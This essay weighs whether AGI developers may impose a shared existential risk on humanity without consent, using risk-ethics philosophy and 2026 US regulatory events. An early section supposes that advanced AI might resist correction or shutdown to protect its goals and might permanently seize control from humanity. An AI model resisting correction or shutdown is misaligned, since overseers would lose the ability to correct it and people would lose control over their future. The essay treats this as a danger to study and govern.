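# Building AGI Without Asking Humanity: The Ethics of Imposing a Shared Existential Risk

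## What is being decided, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started out with that specific aim. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that advanced AI could end in disaster for everyone. They have gone ahead on their own judgement, and most of the people who would suffer the disaster have had no part in the decision. It is as much an ethical question about risk as a technical one about AI whether this is permissible and, if so, what the developers owe everyone else.

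### The danger, and who admits it

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual domain, though the border between it and AGI is blurry. Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of top humans, and treats superintelligence as the highly superhuman version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One such copy would count as AGI, but millions working together might already count as superintelligence.

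An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In the second case, people could survive, even in comfort, while AI systems make the important decisions and humans have no way to regain control. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the people crossing. The risk from AGI falls on everyone on Earth, including the people who build it.

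The argument for expecting catastrophe starts from how developers make these systems. They adjust billions or trillions of numbers until a model scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing out the rules it follows, and they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. So a model may pursue something its developers never intended. They can correct it while it is weak, but a model that can act on its own and outthink its overseers might resist correction, since being shut down would get in the way of almost any goal. Aguirre expects models to pull further ahead of their overseers quickly once AI does AI research as well as human researchers do, because each generation of models would then help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Catastrophe could also come from AI that works exactly as its owners wish, if they use it to make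 weapons of mass destruction or to take power from everyone else.

The risk of extinction from AI is disputed, but some leading developers have themselves endorsed the concern. In May 2023, the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence declaration that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, recalls signing it with fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of AI companies. The declaration gave no probability of extinction and did not commit anyone to stop development or ask permission. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then working for Meta, publicly disagreed. Bengio took the disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty and a sufficient reason for more research into the risks.

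Developers have not withdrawn the warning since. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but recommended only limited rules for now, with stronger ones if the evidence of concrete danger grows. That July, Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns that AI progress might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

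A developer who has signed a statement acknowledging the danger and keeps building needs a different defence from one who thinks the danger is imaginary. The latter may be wrong, even carelessly wrong, but is not knowingly risking other people's lives.

### Who decides at present

As of December 2026, the decision to train a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best models of the day) generally belongs to the company that trains it. No US federal law requires a developer to get permission first. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify,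 using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. An executive order could not have gone much further, because, as the online law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, a compulsory scheme would need a basis in an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

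New York and California are among the US states that have passed laws regulating frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large. Developers that meet these duties of disclosure and care do not have to wait for a public body to approve a training run.

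It is less clear who decides whether a model is released. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to restrict its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. In early July, according to press reports, the administration approved a broad launch.

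The Center for American Progress, a political opponent of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to a licensing system and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising what the administration already does. A White House official denied that this is a licensing system, saying that the White House does not provide approvals for releases, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is correct as a description of the written order, but a company that has just watched its chief rival lose two products within days of their launch has good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

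The review covers only part of the danger because its threshold is about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift in federal attention from making AI systems act on human values to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks. A model could therefore pass the review without anyone in government asking whether its developers can control it. The plan also exempted lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Developers publish these models for anyone to download, which makes them very hard to recall.

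Reviewing a model only at release leaves another gap, because by then the company has trained it and may have used it internally for months, for instance to speed up its own AI research. If the worry is recursive self-improvement, the most important decisions may come during that internal use. Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by early December 2026, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

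### Telling people, asking them and getting permission

Complaints that AI companies "never asked" can mean several things, and a company could satisfy one version of the complaint while ignoring the rest.

The least demanding step a developer can take is to tell people what it is building and what might go wrong. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, when it warned that an earlier version of Mythos could find software flaws that malicious hackers might exploit. People who heard the warning could prepare, but they had no say in whether such a model should exist.

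Consultation, which goes a step further, means asking those affected for their views without being bound by the answer. The executive order, as written, provides for something close to this. Officials can examine a model and raise objections, but the company may still release it. The consultation is very narrow, though, since the only views that must be heard are those of one government's officials.

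Consent is permission a person gives, and can refuse to give, for what someone else does to them. In a drug trial, doctors may not give the drug to anyone who hasn't signed a consent form, but if one person refuses, the trial goes on with other volunteers. AGI is different because nobody can build it for the willing and spare everyone else its risks. If each person could refuse AGI as they can refuse a drug, a single refusal would stop the project for the whole world.

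Authorisation is permission given on behalf of a public through a procedure entitled to bind everyone in that public, including those who disagree. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, is an attempt to create such a procedure. An elected Congress would pass the law, and developers would then need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The approvals of summer 2026 are harder to classify. Officials gave OpenAI permission for a wider launch, but that may not amount to public authorisation. Representative Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the third bill, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." If Trahan is right, people in government gave permission without the public's authorisation. The public was not well informed either. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in August without publishing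 it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed the models it covered among the things outsiders did not know. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use these models as quietly moving out of open politics.

### What "unilateral" means

Development is unilateral when a company or country pursues AGI without the agreement of the others exposed to the risk. The simplest case is a company that starts a training run because its executives have decided to.

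A country can act unilaterally too, even when it follows its own laws. Suppose Congress passed the MONITOR Act and a regulator approved a dangerous model after public hearings. Americans would have authorised the risk through their institutions, but people in Nigeria or Brazil, who would die in the same catastrophe, would not have. Nor would people outside China have authorised a risk approved in Beijing, and American rules do little to restrain Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions, who said that the US framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces and that "China doesn't care about that."

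Several companies acting together can also be unilateral in this sense. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have jointly made safety pledges under an accord with the White House. The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Such pledges may well reduce the danger, but even an agreement among all the developers in the world would not include the people they expose to it.

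Confusingly, people in the industry also use "unilateral" to describe stopping alone. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down "unilaterally". A company that stops alone bears the commercial cost alone, and may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Stopping alone still differs from going ahead alone, because a company that stops does not itself build the thing that might kill other people. People disagree about whether stopping wrongs anyone in another way, by delaying benefits they need.

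### The question

May an actor that believes the risk is real build AGI without asking the people who share that risk, and what does it owe them if it does?

One answer is that going ahead wrongs those people, even if everything turns out well, because it stakes their lives and their future on a gamble they never accepted. A second answer is that no private company, however careful, has the standing to settle such a matter for everyone, so only a public authority could permit it. Aguirre takes this view furthest, holding that any decision to build systems beyond human control should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole".

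Defenders of the more cautious developers argue that if someone is going to build AGI regardless, the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Others argue that delay also harms people who haven't been consulted, including those who will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

Under any of these views, permission to go ahead could come with conditions. Critics and some developers most often propose duties to study the danger, let outsiders check the results, and help build the means of slowing down or stopping.

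## The case that going ahead wrongs the people put at risk

A developer could wrong billions of people by building AGI even if it never harms any of them. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers who believe their own warnings knowingly expose everyone on Earth to a chance of death.
2. Each person has a claim against others that they not do this without that person's consent or an adequate justification.
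3. The developers have neither.
4. So they wrong each person they expose, even if AGI turns out well.

A claim is a right against someone in particular, and you wrong a person when you deny them something you owe them. This is narrower than acting wrongly, since a man who burns his own priceless painting may act wrongly without wronging anybody.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from developers themselves. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary will reject this premise. Among those who accept it, the dispute is over whether people have such a claim and what would count as an adequate justification.

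### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to rise, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no.

The comparison was with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI has since released that model and several stronger ones, and none has caused a catastrophe. This doesn't settle whether releasing them was acceptable, just as landing safely on the far side of the canal wouldn't justify the driver's decision.

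Häggström lists three ways releasing an AI model differs from jumping the bridge, and argues that all three make the developer's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's.

One difference is that the passenger knows the chance of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Not knowing a probability doesn't make it high, so this point needs some support. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of someone who has carefully checked a revolver, found it empty, and may say they know it is unloaded. If another person then points it at their head and asks "May I then pull the trigger?", they can still reasonably refuse, because even a remote chance of a mistake matters when their life is at stake. A developer's confidence that a model is safe may likewise be enough for planning a product launch but not for risking other people's lives.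 Häggström concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

The stakes differ too. The jump saves five minutes and endangers four people, while a new model might do a vast amount of good but endangers eight billion people and the rest of the biosphere. This difference less clearly favours Häggström, because the possible benefits are larger as well as the possible losses. A passenger who was bleeding to death might well tell the driver to jump. Häggström thinks the possible loss from AI still exceeds the possible gain by many orders of magnitude, but people who expect AI to cure most diseases would dispute that. The taxi example can't settle this disagreement because it assumes a trivial benefit.

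Finally, the driver asks the passengers before jumping, whereas Altman, in Häggström's words, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives are at stake. A driver who jumped without asking would have denied the passengers a decision about their own lives. Most people would think the passengers had a complaint even after a safe landing, though philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what the complaint is.

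### How a risk can wrong someone who comes to no harm

Expected-utility reasoning, a common way of deciding about risk, can't explain the complaint that going ahead wrongs the people put at risk. People who use it multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, this method makes no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some gain and exposing someone else to it for the same gain. Someone who reasons this way may still oppose building AGI, but only because another option has a higher total.

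Rights are a more natural basis for this case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, starts its discussion of AI as an existential threat with the right to life, because other rights derive from it. But a right not to be killed is different from a right not to be put in danger.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, imagines playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out. The gun doesn't fire, and Thomson sees no reason to think the man has suffered a harm. People often prefer a bruise to a small chance of death, but that preference doesn't make the chance a harm. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* also distinguishes harming someone from wronging them, and mentions two accounts of wronging. On one, you wrong someone by indefensibly violating their right. On the other, you wrong them by failing to treat them as someone to whom you owe a justification.

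Thomson agrees that the shooter acts wrongly, but doubts that the victim's rights explain why. If people had a right against every risk, she argues, someone who threw a log onto a highway would infringe the rights of everybody who could conceivably have tripped over it, including a person who was in Hong Kong that day. It is also unclear which harm the thrower has risked, since a walker who tripped might get a bruise or a broken neck. She prefers to say that roulette is wrong because the risk is high and nothing in the circumstances makes it permissible. If she is right, AGI developers might act wrongly without wronging each person they endanger.

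These doubts have less force against AGI than against logs. Nobody has to guess who is in danger, because everyone is, and extinction is as definite a harm as a bullet in the head. (A permanent loss of human control is less definite.)

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek gives a reason to think that people put at risk have a complaint of their own. Exposing them to a risk closes off options that would otherwise have been safe, which leaves them less free to shape their own lives whether or not harm follows. Cautious people can avoid some risks by giving up smoking or staying off motorways, but no amount of caution would let them opt out of the risk from AGI.

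### When a risk is justified

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the general right that Thomson doubts, a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. To make this workable, McCarthy allows a large enough good to outweigh a right. If you suddenly need a drug to stay alive, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday, you may take what you need, but you owe the neighbour for it afterwards. The good must be greater than the burden on the person whose right you infringe, and probably much greater. For some burdens, perhaps no amount of good is enough.

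McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a 10-unit harm is then as great a burden as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. So a little good is enough to justify a small risk, but a large risk needs a great deal of good to justify it unless the person consents.

The calculation uses the chance of harm at the time of acting, so a lucky outcome can't cancel the infringement. McCarthy admits there are good reasons for judging acts by their actual results. Anyone who judges them that way will reject the conclusion that AGI developers wrong people even if everything goes well.

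McCarthy also thinks that risks to many people add up. In one example, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. He could dump it in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, giving a million people a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each. Each person downstream faces a tenth of the neighbour's risk, but on average one of them will die. McCarthy argues that if the saving can't justify using the pond, it can't justify using the river. By the same reasoning, a company that endangers eight billion people needs a far better justification than one that endangers only its own staff.

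Compensation can help justify a risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes three ways of treating a risky act: ban it, allow it if those responsible pay anyone they injure, or allow it if they pay everyone they put at risk. Paying only the injured is much easier to administer. McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full payment after an injury compensates people for bearing the risk, however likely the injury was.

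Nozick sees limits to this. He thinks some frightening acts should be banned even if every victim is paid. If a man told you that he might break your arm next month, and would give you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. Nobody would pay all the people who worried but never got hurt. And if no payment can make up for an injury, a rule that allows the injury only with compensation in effect forbids it.

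Death is the hardest case for such a rule. Nozick's partial answer is to pay the estates of the dead, because people could sell the right to that payment while alive and enjoy the money.

A developer might claim compensation for a ban too, but Nozick's reasoning seems not to support the claim. He thinks society should compensate an epileptic whom it forbids to drive, because nearly everyone drives and being unable to is a serious disadvantage. But he thinks society owes nothing to a manufacturer who loses money because the neighbours won't allow an unusually dangerous process, and an AGI company looks more like the manufacturer than the epileptic.

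### Why AGI is unlike ordinary dangers

If everyone died, a developer could not compensate the dead through their estates, because there would be no heirs and no company left to pay them. Extinction would also remove the advantage McCarthy likes most about payment after the event, which is that nobody has to know the probability in advance. A developer could instead pay everyone beforehand for bearing the risk, but a fair price would depend on a probability that nobody knows.

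No one can opt out of this risk. A nervous traveller can avoid flying, and a family can move away from a chemical plant, though it may cost them a lot. Someone who has never used AI is as exposed to a runaway superintelligence as the engineers who built it. The engineers' own exposure shows that they are sincere, but it doesn't give them permission to endanger others, just as a taxi driver may not risk his passengers' lives merely because he is in the car too.

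Everyone would also die together. That strengthens each person's complaint, even though a 1% chance of dying along with everybody else is no greater than a 1% chance of dying alone, because people care about what they leave behind. A parent who dies in a road accident can at least hope that the children will be all right. An accident also normally leaves survivors who can find out what went wrong, punish the negligent and change the rules.

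Hansson has proposed a test for ordinary risks that building AGI has trouble passing. Everyone starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic comes close to meeting this condition, since drivers endanger one another but nearly all of them gain from being able to travel. Nozick describes a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death.

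With AGI, a small number of people impose the risk on billions of others, who impose no comparable risk in return. Developers can reply that everyone will share the benefits, which could turn out to be true if AI ends most disease. But Hansson's test applies to each person exposed, and the same gamble may be good for a dying 80-year-old and terrible for a healthy child. The test also requires an actual system for making sure the gains reach the people who bore the risk, so a developer's hope that they will spread is not enough.

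### Is it an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary people might view the deployment of AGI as a hostile act, and that betting their lives without asking them would be reason enough, even if the outcome were good. It gives the example of a stranger who drugs a short-sighted person in an alley and successfully performs laser eye surgery. The victim would see better but would still have lost the chance to decide. The example is effective partly because it includes a physical assault, which building AGI does not.

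The essay also argues that AGI would be threatening even if it did exactly what its makers wanted, because it would spread their values across a world that doesn't share them. Its author imagines all eight billion people filing past someone who is about to switch on such a system. Each is calmly told what is about to happen and given a gun, and can stop the launch only by shooting that person. The author guesses that the person would be dead before the hundredth visitor. If the guess is right, it shows that people would object very strongly, but not that they would be entitled to shoot.

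The word "aggression" matters because people may normally use force to defend themselves against an aggressor. McCarthy allows force against someone who imposes a risk only if the risk is impermissible, the force is necessary to prevent it, and the response is proportionate. So someone who wants to call AGI developers aggressors must first show independently that the developers have no adequate justification for imposing the risk.

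Conduct can also be dangerous without being an attack. Rabinowitz's doctoral thesis criticising Nozick, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), discusses when people may forcibly prevent a "non-aggressive risky act". Burri's *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* asks whether even a permissible activity can make a person liable to defensive force if it later threatens someone unjustifiably. Whether people may use force to stop a developer therefore depends only partly on whether the developer is an aggressor.

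Intentions also matter. McCarthy compares a Sunday drive, which gives a man living by the road a one-in-a-million chance of death, with a game of Russian roulette that gives him the same chance for the same amount of pleasure. Many people would permit the drive but forbid the game. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the difference between foreseeing a bad result and intending it. AGI developers foresee a possible catastrophe but want to avoid it, so they are closer to a reckless driver than to an attacker, although the danger is far greater.

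A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that its basic argument would also condemn industrialisation, and that treating any technical progress as a prelude to aggression would give states a pretext for pre-emptive war. The commenter did accept a narrower argument, that if others have good reasons not to build AGI, whoever builds it may gain the power to attack them later, when they can no longer defend themselves. The accusation of aggression plainly fits a state that builds AGI to conquer its rivals, but not a company that takes a terrible risk in the hope of curing cancer. People who want to stop that company can try legislation first.

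### The objection from ordinary life

A right against risk seems to forbid almost everything. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses the example of making toast, which exposes someone else to a roughly one-in-billions chance of dying in a fire. If that person has a right against every such risk, nobody may make toast without permission, let alone drive. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this the "Paralysis Problem". In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker applies a version of it to AGI. He argues that people with a duty-based ethics would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy, because AGI only raises the possibility that people will die.

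One reply is that people have a right only against high risks. This would permit making toast, but it requires a line between high and low risks, and any line has strange results. If a one-in-a-million chance of death falls below the line, someone could play Russian roulette on a stranger, using a gun with one bullet and a million chambers, without infringing any right. The man with the noxious chemical could also pour it into the river without infringing any right.

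McCarthy's sliding scale works better. On this view, making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but so slightly that wanting breakfast is enough to justify it. A 10% chance of death is at least a hundred million times greater than the risk from the toaster, and needs a correspondingly greater justification. Someone can therefore make toast and consistently object to building AGI.

But if this reply is right and enough good can justify imposing a risk, then enough good might justify building AGI, and the right against risk can't rule it out in advance.

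### The objection that everyone gets a veto

Asking for consent creates another difficulty when a project affects everyone. Häggström considers whether informed consent could be extended from medicine to large engineering projects, such as attempts to alter the climate. He finds that giving every person a veto would stop the technological progress that has made societies rich, but that without a veto some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He reports Hansson's view, from 2006, that an arrangement without individual vetoes shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

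Jukka Varelius, another philosopher Häggström cites, wrote in 2008 about the prospects of collective informed consent. If a group votes to accept a risk, the decision also binds the members who voted against it, and they haven't consented.

Häggström accepts that medical consent is a poor model, but thinks companies would still need collective democratic consent. This would be authorisation rather than consent in the medical sense, and in Häggström's view it would take elections fought over AI risk and a well-informed electorate.

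McCarthy thinks that even someone who may impose a risk without consent ought to seek it first, unless doing so would be unduly onerous. This duty is weaker than a requirement to obtain consent, because it gives nobody a veto. Seeking consent is often onerous because nobody knows who will bear the risk, or because too many people will. Developers of AGI know that everyone will bear it, so only the second difficulty applies to them. Asking that many people would be hard, but that is a poor excuse for not asking any of them.

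Nozick argues that the best way to learn what someone would have charged for permission is to negotiate with them, and that any other method would be highly inaccurate. This suggests that developers can't just assume, without asking, that any sensible person would accept a small risk for the large benefits of AGI. Developers with a commercial interest in the answer are especially likely to get it wrong.

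### The version that survives

People who knowingly expose others to a serious chance of death owe each of them a justification, which must be stronger the greater the danger is and the less the others can do to escape it. This claim survives the objections, and it is more limited than a personal veto or an absolute right against every risk, which are both too strong. If we should judge risky acts by what the actor knew at the time, AGI developers who go ahead without such a justification wrong the people they expose.

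Someone who understands the danger and wants AGI anyway has consented to the risk, so developers don't wrong that person by going ahead. But that person can't consent for their neighbours or, less obviously, for their children.

The hardest premise to establish is that developers have no adequate justification. Häggström suggests that developers go ahead partly because they believe someone else will if they don't, and warns that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. In some cases, though, this explanation could be an excuse. If a careful developer really did reduce everyone's chance of dying by building AGI before a reckless one could, it could justify itself on that ground even to people who had never agreed to the project. It could also point to the people whose lives AGI would save. Either way, it would owe the people at risk evidence they could check, for the same reason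 that a person with a revolver at their head needn't take someone's word that it is empty.

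## The case that only public authority can permit the risk

A developer that owes everyone a justification shouldn't also judge whether that justification is good enough. Executives at the leading companies could gain or lose fortunes depending on the answer. Even an executive with nothing to gain would be deciding for people who disagree, since some would accept a 1% chance of extinction for a cure for cancer and others would refuse even a one-in-a-million chance. Since giving everyone a veto is unworkable, defenders of this second view ask that a collective decision authorise the risk.

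Such decisions are necessary in what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls the "circumstances of politics", when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. AGI fits this description unusually well, because if anyone builds it, everyone bears the risk. If people can't each have their own way, giving them an equal say at least avoids ranking one person's judgement above everyone else's, as happens when a chief executive decides alone for eight billion others.

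On this view public authority is necessary, though it may not be enough. A parliament could vote to take a reckless risk, and the people it endangered would still have a complaint about the risk, even though they could no longer object to who made the decision.

### Who should have a say

Democracies usually take for granted who may vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked how a group could properly decide this. It can't decide by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote on the question. Goodin starts instead from the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If votes exist to protect people's interests, giving them only to people on one side of a border seems arbitrary.

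The principle is hard to apply because who a decision affects depends on how it turns out. If a company in San Francisco decides against building AGI, a healthy farmer in Bolivia may hardly notice, but if the company goes ahead, the farmer may die. Since voters must be chosen before the outcome is known, Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for almost any decision means practically everyone in the world.

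Many readers take this as a reason to reject the principle, since it seems to give the Bolivian farmer a vote on Danish pensions. The conclusion is much less strange for AGI, because the developers' own warnings imply that everyone's life is at stake, including the farmer's, without any far-fetched chain of events.

Nozick offered a different kind of counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Having a lot at stake doesn't give you a say in a decision that belongs to someone else by right. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, but it gives AI companies little support, because nobody thinks a company has the right to decide whether a stranger survives. A narrower principle, that people should have a say in decisions that put their lives at risk, avoids the counterexample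 and still covers everyone on Earth in this case.

Under the main rival to the all-affected principle, only people subject to a decision's coercion are entitled to a say in it. Officials enforce a tax law against those who disobey, so the people subject to that law are entitled to a part in making it. On this view, a decision that merely changes people's prospects doesn't need their authorisation. The principle can also apply across borders. Arash Abizadeh, another political philosopher, has used it to argue that foreigners should have a say in border controls, because border guards use force against them.

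A training run doesn't order anybody to do anything, so on the coercion principle the Bolivian farmer has no say in it, though Californians may be entitled to a say in the laws that protect a data centre. That result is uncomfortable, because people could have a say over a parking fine but not over a risk of death. The argument also leaves out the risk of coercion that a company imposes on the farmer if its systems could permanently take control from humanity. Everyone would then live under decisions they could not resist or overturn, and it would be hard to find a clearer case of coercion.

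Someone who holds the coercion principle can answer that foreigners don't need votes to be protected, because they have a right not to be killed that every country ought to respect whatever its voters want. That seems correct, but it makes things harder for the developers, since there would then be some risks that no national electorate could permit.

### Domination

Philip Pettit and other "republican" theorists (the name has nothing to do with the American party) use the word "domination" for being subject to another's power to decide matters that affect you, with no control over how that power is used. They think a slave whose kind master never beats them is still unfree, because the master could change their mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

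Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this idea to danger in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022). They argue that exposing someone to a risk can be wrong because of the power one party holds over the other, even when no harm follows. On this view, the victim in Thomson's roulette case has a complaint whether or not a risk is itself a harm. The view also avoids some of the trouble with unknown probabilities, since people can know that their safety depends on someone else's unchecked choice without knowing the odds.

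Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer a way to see who holds this power. They separate the people who decide on a risk from those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it, though one person can belong to more than one group. In one of their examples, the company that runs a robotaxi service makes decisions about safety. A passenger is exposed to the risk but gets a ride, while a pedestrian who never uses the service may be exposed without benefiting.

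The executives who make the decisions about AGI stand to benefit from it, and they bear the risk like everyone else. Their customers also benefit and bear the risk, but have no say in the decisions. Someone without an internet connection bears the risk and, for now, neither benefits nor has a say. Keeping promises to share the benefits widely would make that person better off, but would still give them no say.

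Douglas and colleagues describe people who can't make decisions about an AI system as dependent on those who can, which puts them at risk of domination. They argue that decision-makers' ethical responsibilities stop this dependence from turning into domination. Whether that works seems to depend on who enforces the responsibilities. A master who sincerely recognises duties to a slave still dominates the slave if nobody holds the master to those duties.

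A lorry driver could swerve into a cyclist, but the driver answers to licensing authorities, police and courts, under laws that the cyclist has a share in making. A critic who cites the driver's power as evidence that domination is everywhere might be overlooking these controls. AI companies also answer to courts and regulators, and that may be enough control for ordinary harms. It isn't enough for extinction, because no court would be left to hear the case, so the people exposed would need some control over the decision before the company makes it.

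A developer could be careful, honest, well-meaning and even right about the risk, and still dominate the people it exposes to that risk. More safety research wouldn't remove this complaint, but giving a veto to someone who answers to the public would at least reduce it.

### What the companies have left to the public

Critics of the AI industry have recently made this argument. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people" while professing support for democracy. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate process for a technology this transformative would start with whether to build it at all. Lovely thinks Amodei has already made that decision for everyone, leaving the public at most some input into the details.

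Lovely's example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help update the "constitution" that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave. The company was free to ignore the results, and Lovely calls the practice little more than dressed-up "market research". That may be harsh, because such an exercise can improve a product in ways its users care about. But the participants were only consulted, and only about how Claude should behave, on the assumption that Claude would exist.

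Lovely also says that the public would refuse AGI if it had the chance. Polls and citizens' assemblies are relevant to that prediction, but the argument about legitimacy would hold even if most people would have said yes, because the companies went ahead without finding out.

Amodei has conceded much of this. In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he had always supported regulation.

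His proposals have since become stronger. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that he told ABC News in June 2026 that government should have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology. His preferred model is aviation, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*. Independent testers would examine frontier systems before release and block the ones that fail. When CBS asked him that September whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments". He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then softened the offer, saying he didn't know about "handing over" but favoured "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which would be "the work of years".

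These replies don't meet Lovely's objection, although they would take real power away from Anthropic. A power to block deployment applies only after a company has built the system, and an aviation regulator decides which aircraft may fly but has no say over whether people should build aircraft. In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in "how this technology is used", which again concerns use rather than whether to build it.

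Timing is also a problem. Lovely points out that Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, while joint governance would take years, so the AI might arrive before the authority that was supposed to permit it. In a podcast interview in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. Their slowness is a good argument for a faster public procedure, but a much weaker one for letting a company decide in the meantime.

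Amodei may have given the best statement of the case against his own position in November 2026, when he responded to an Axios report that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. He called it absurd to suggest that he agreed, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", as reported by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports him as arguing that the case against autocratic rule applies equally to rule by AI. If good judgement doesn't entitle a wise machine to decide for everyone, it would seem not to entitle a careful company either.

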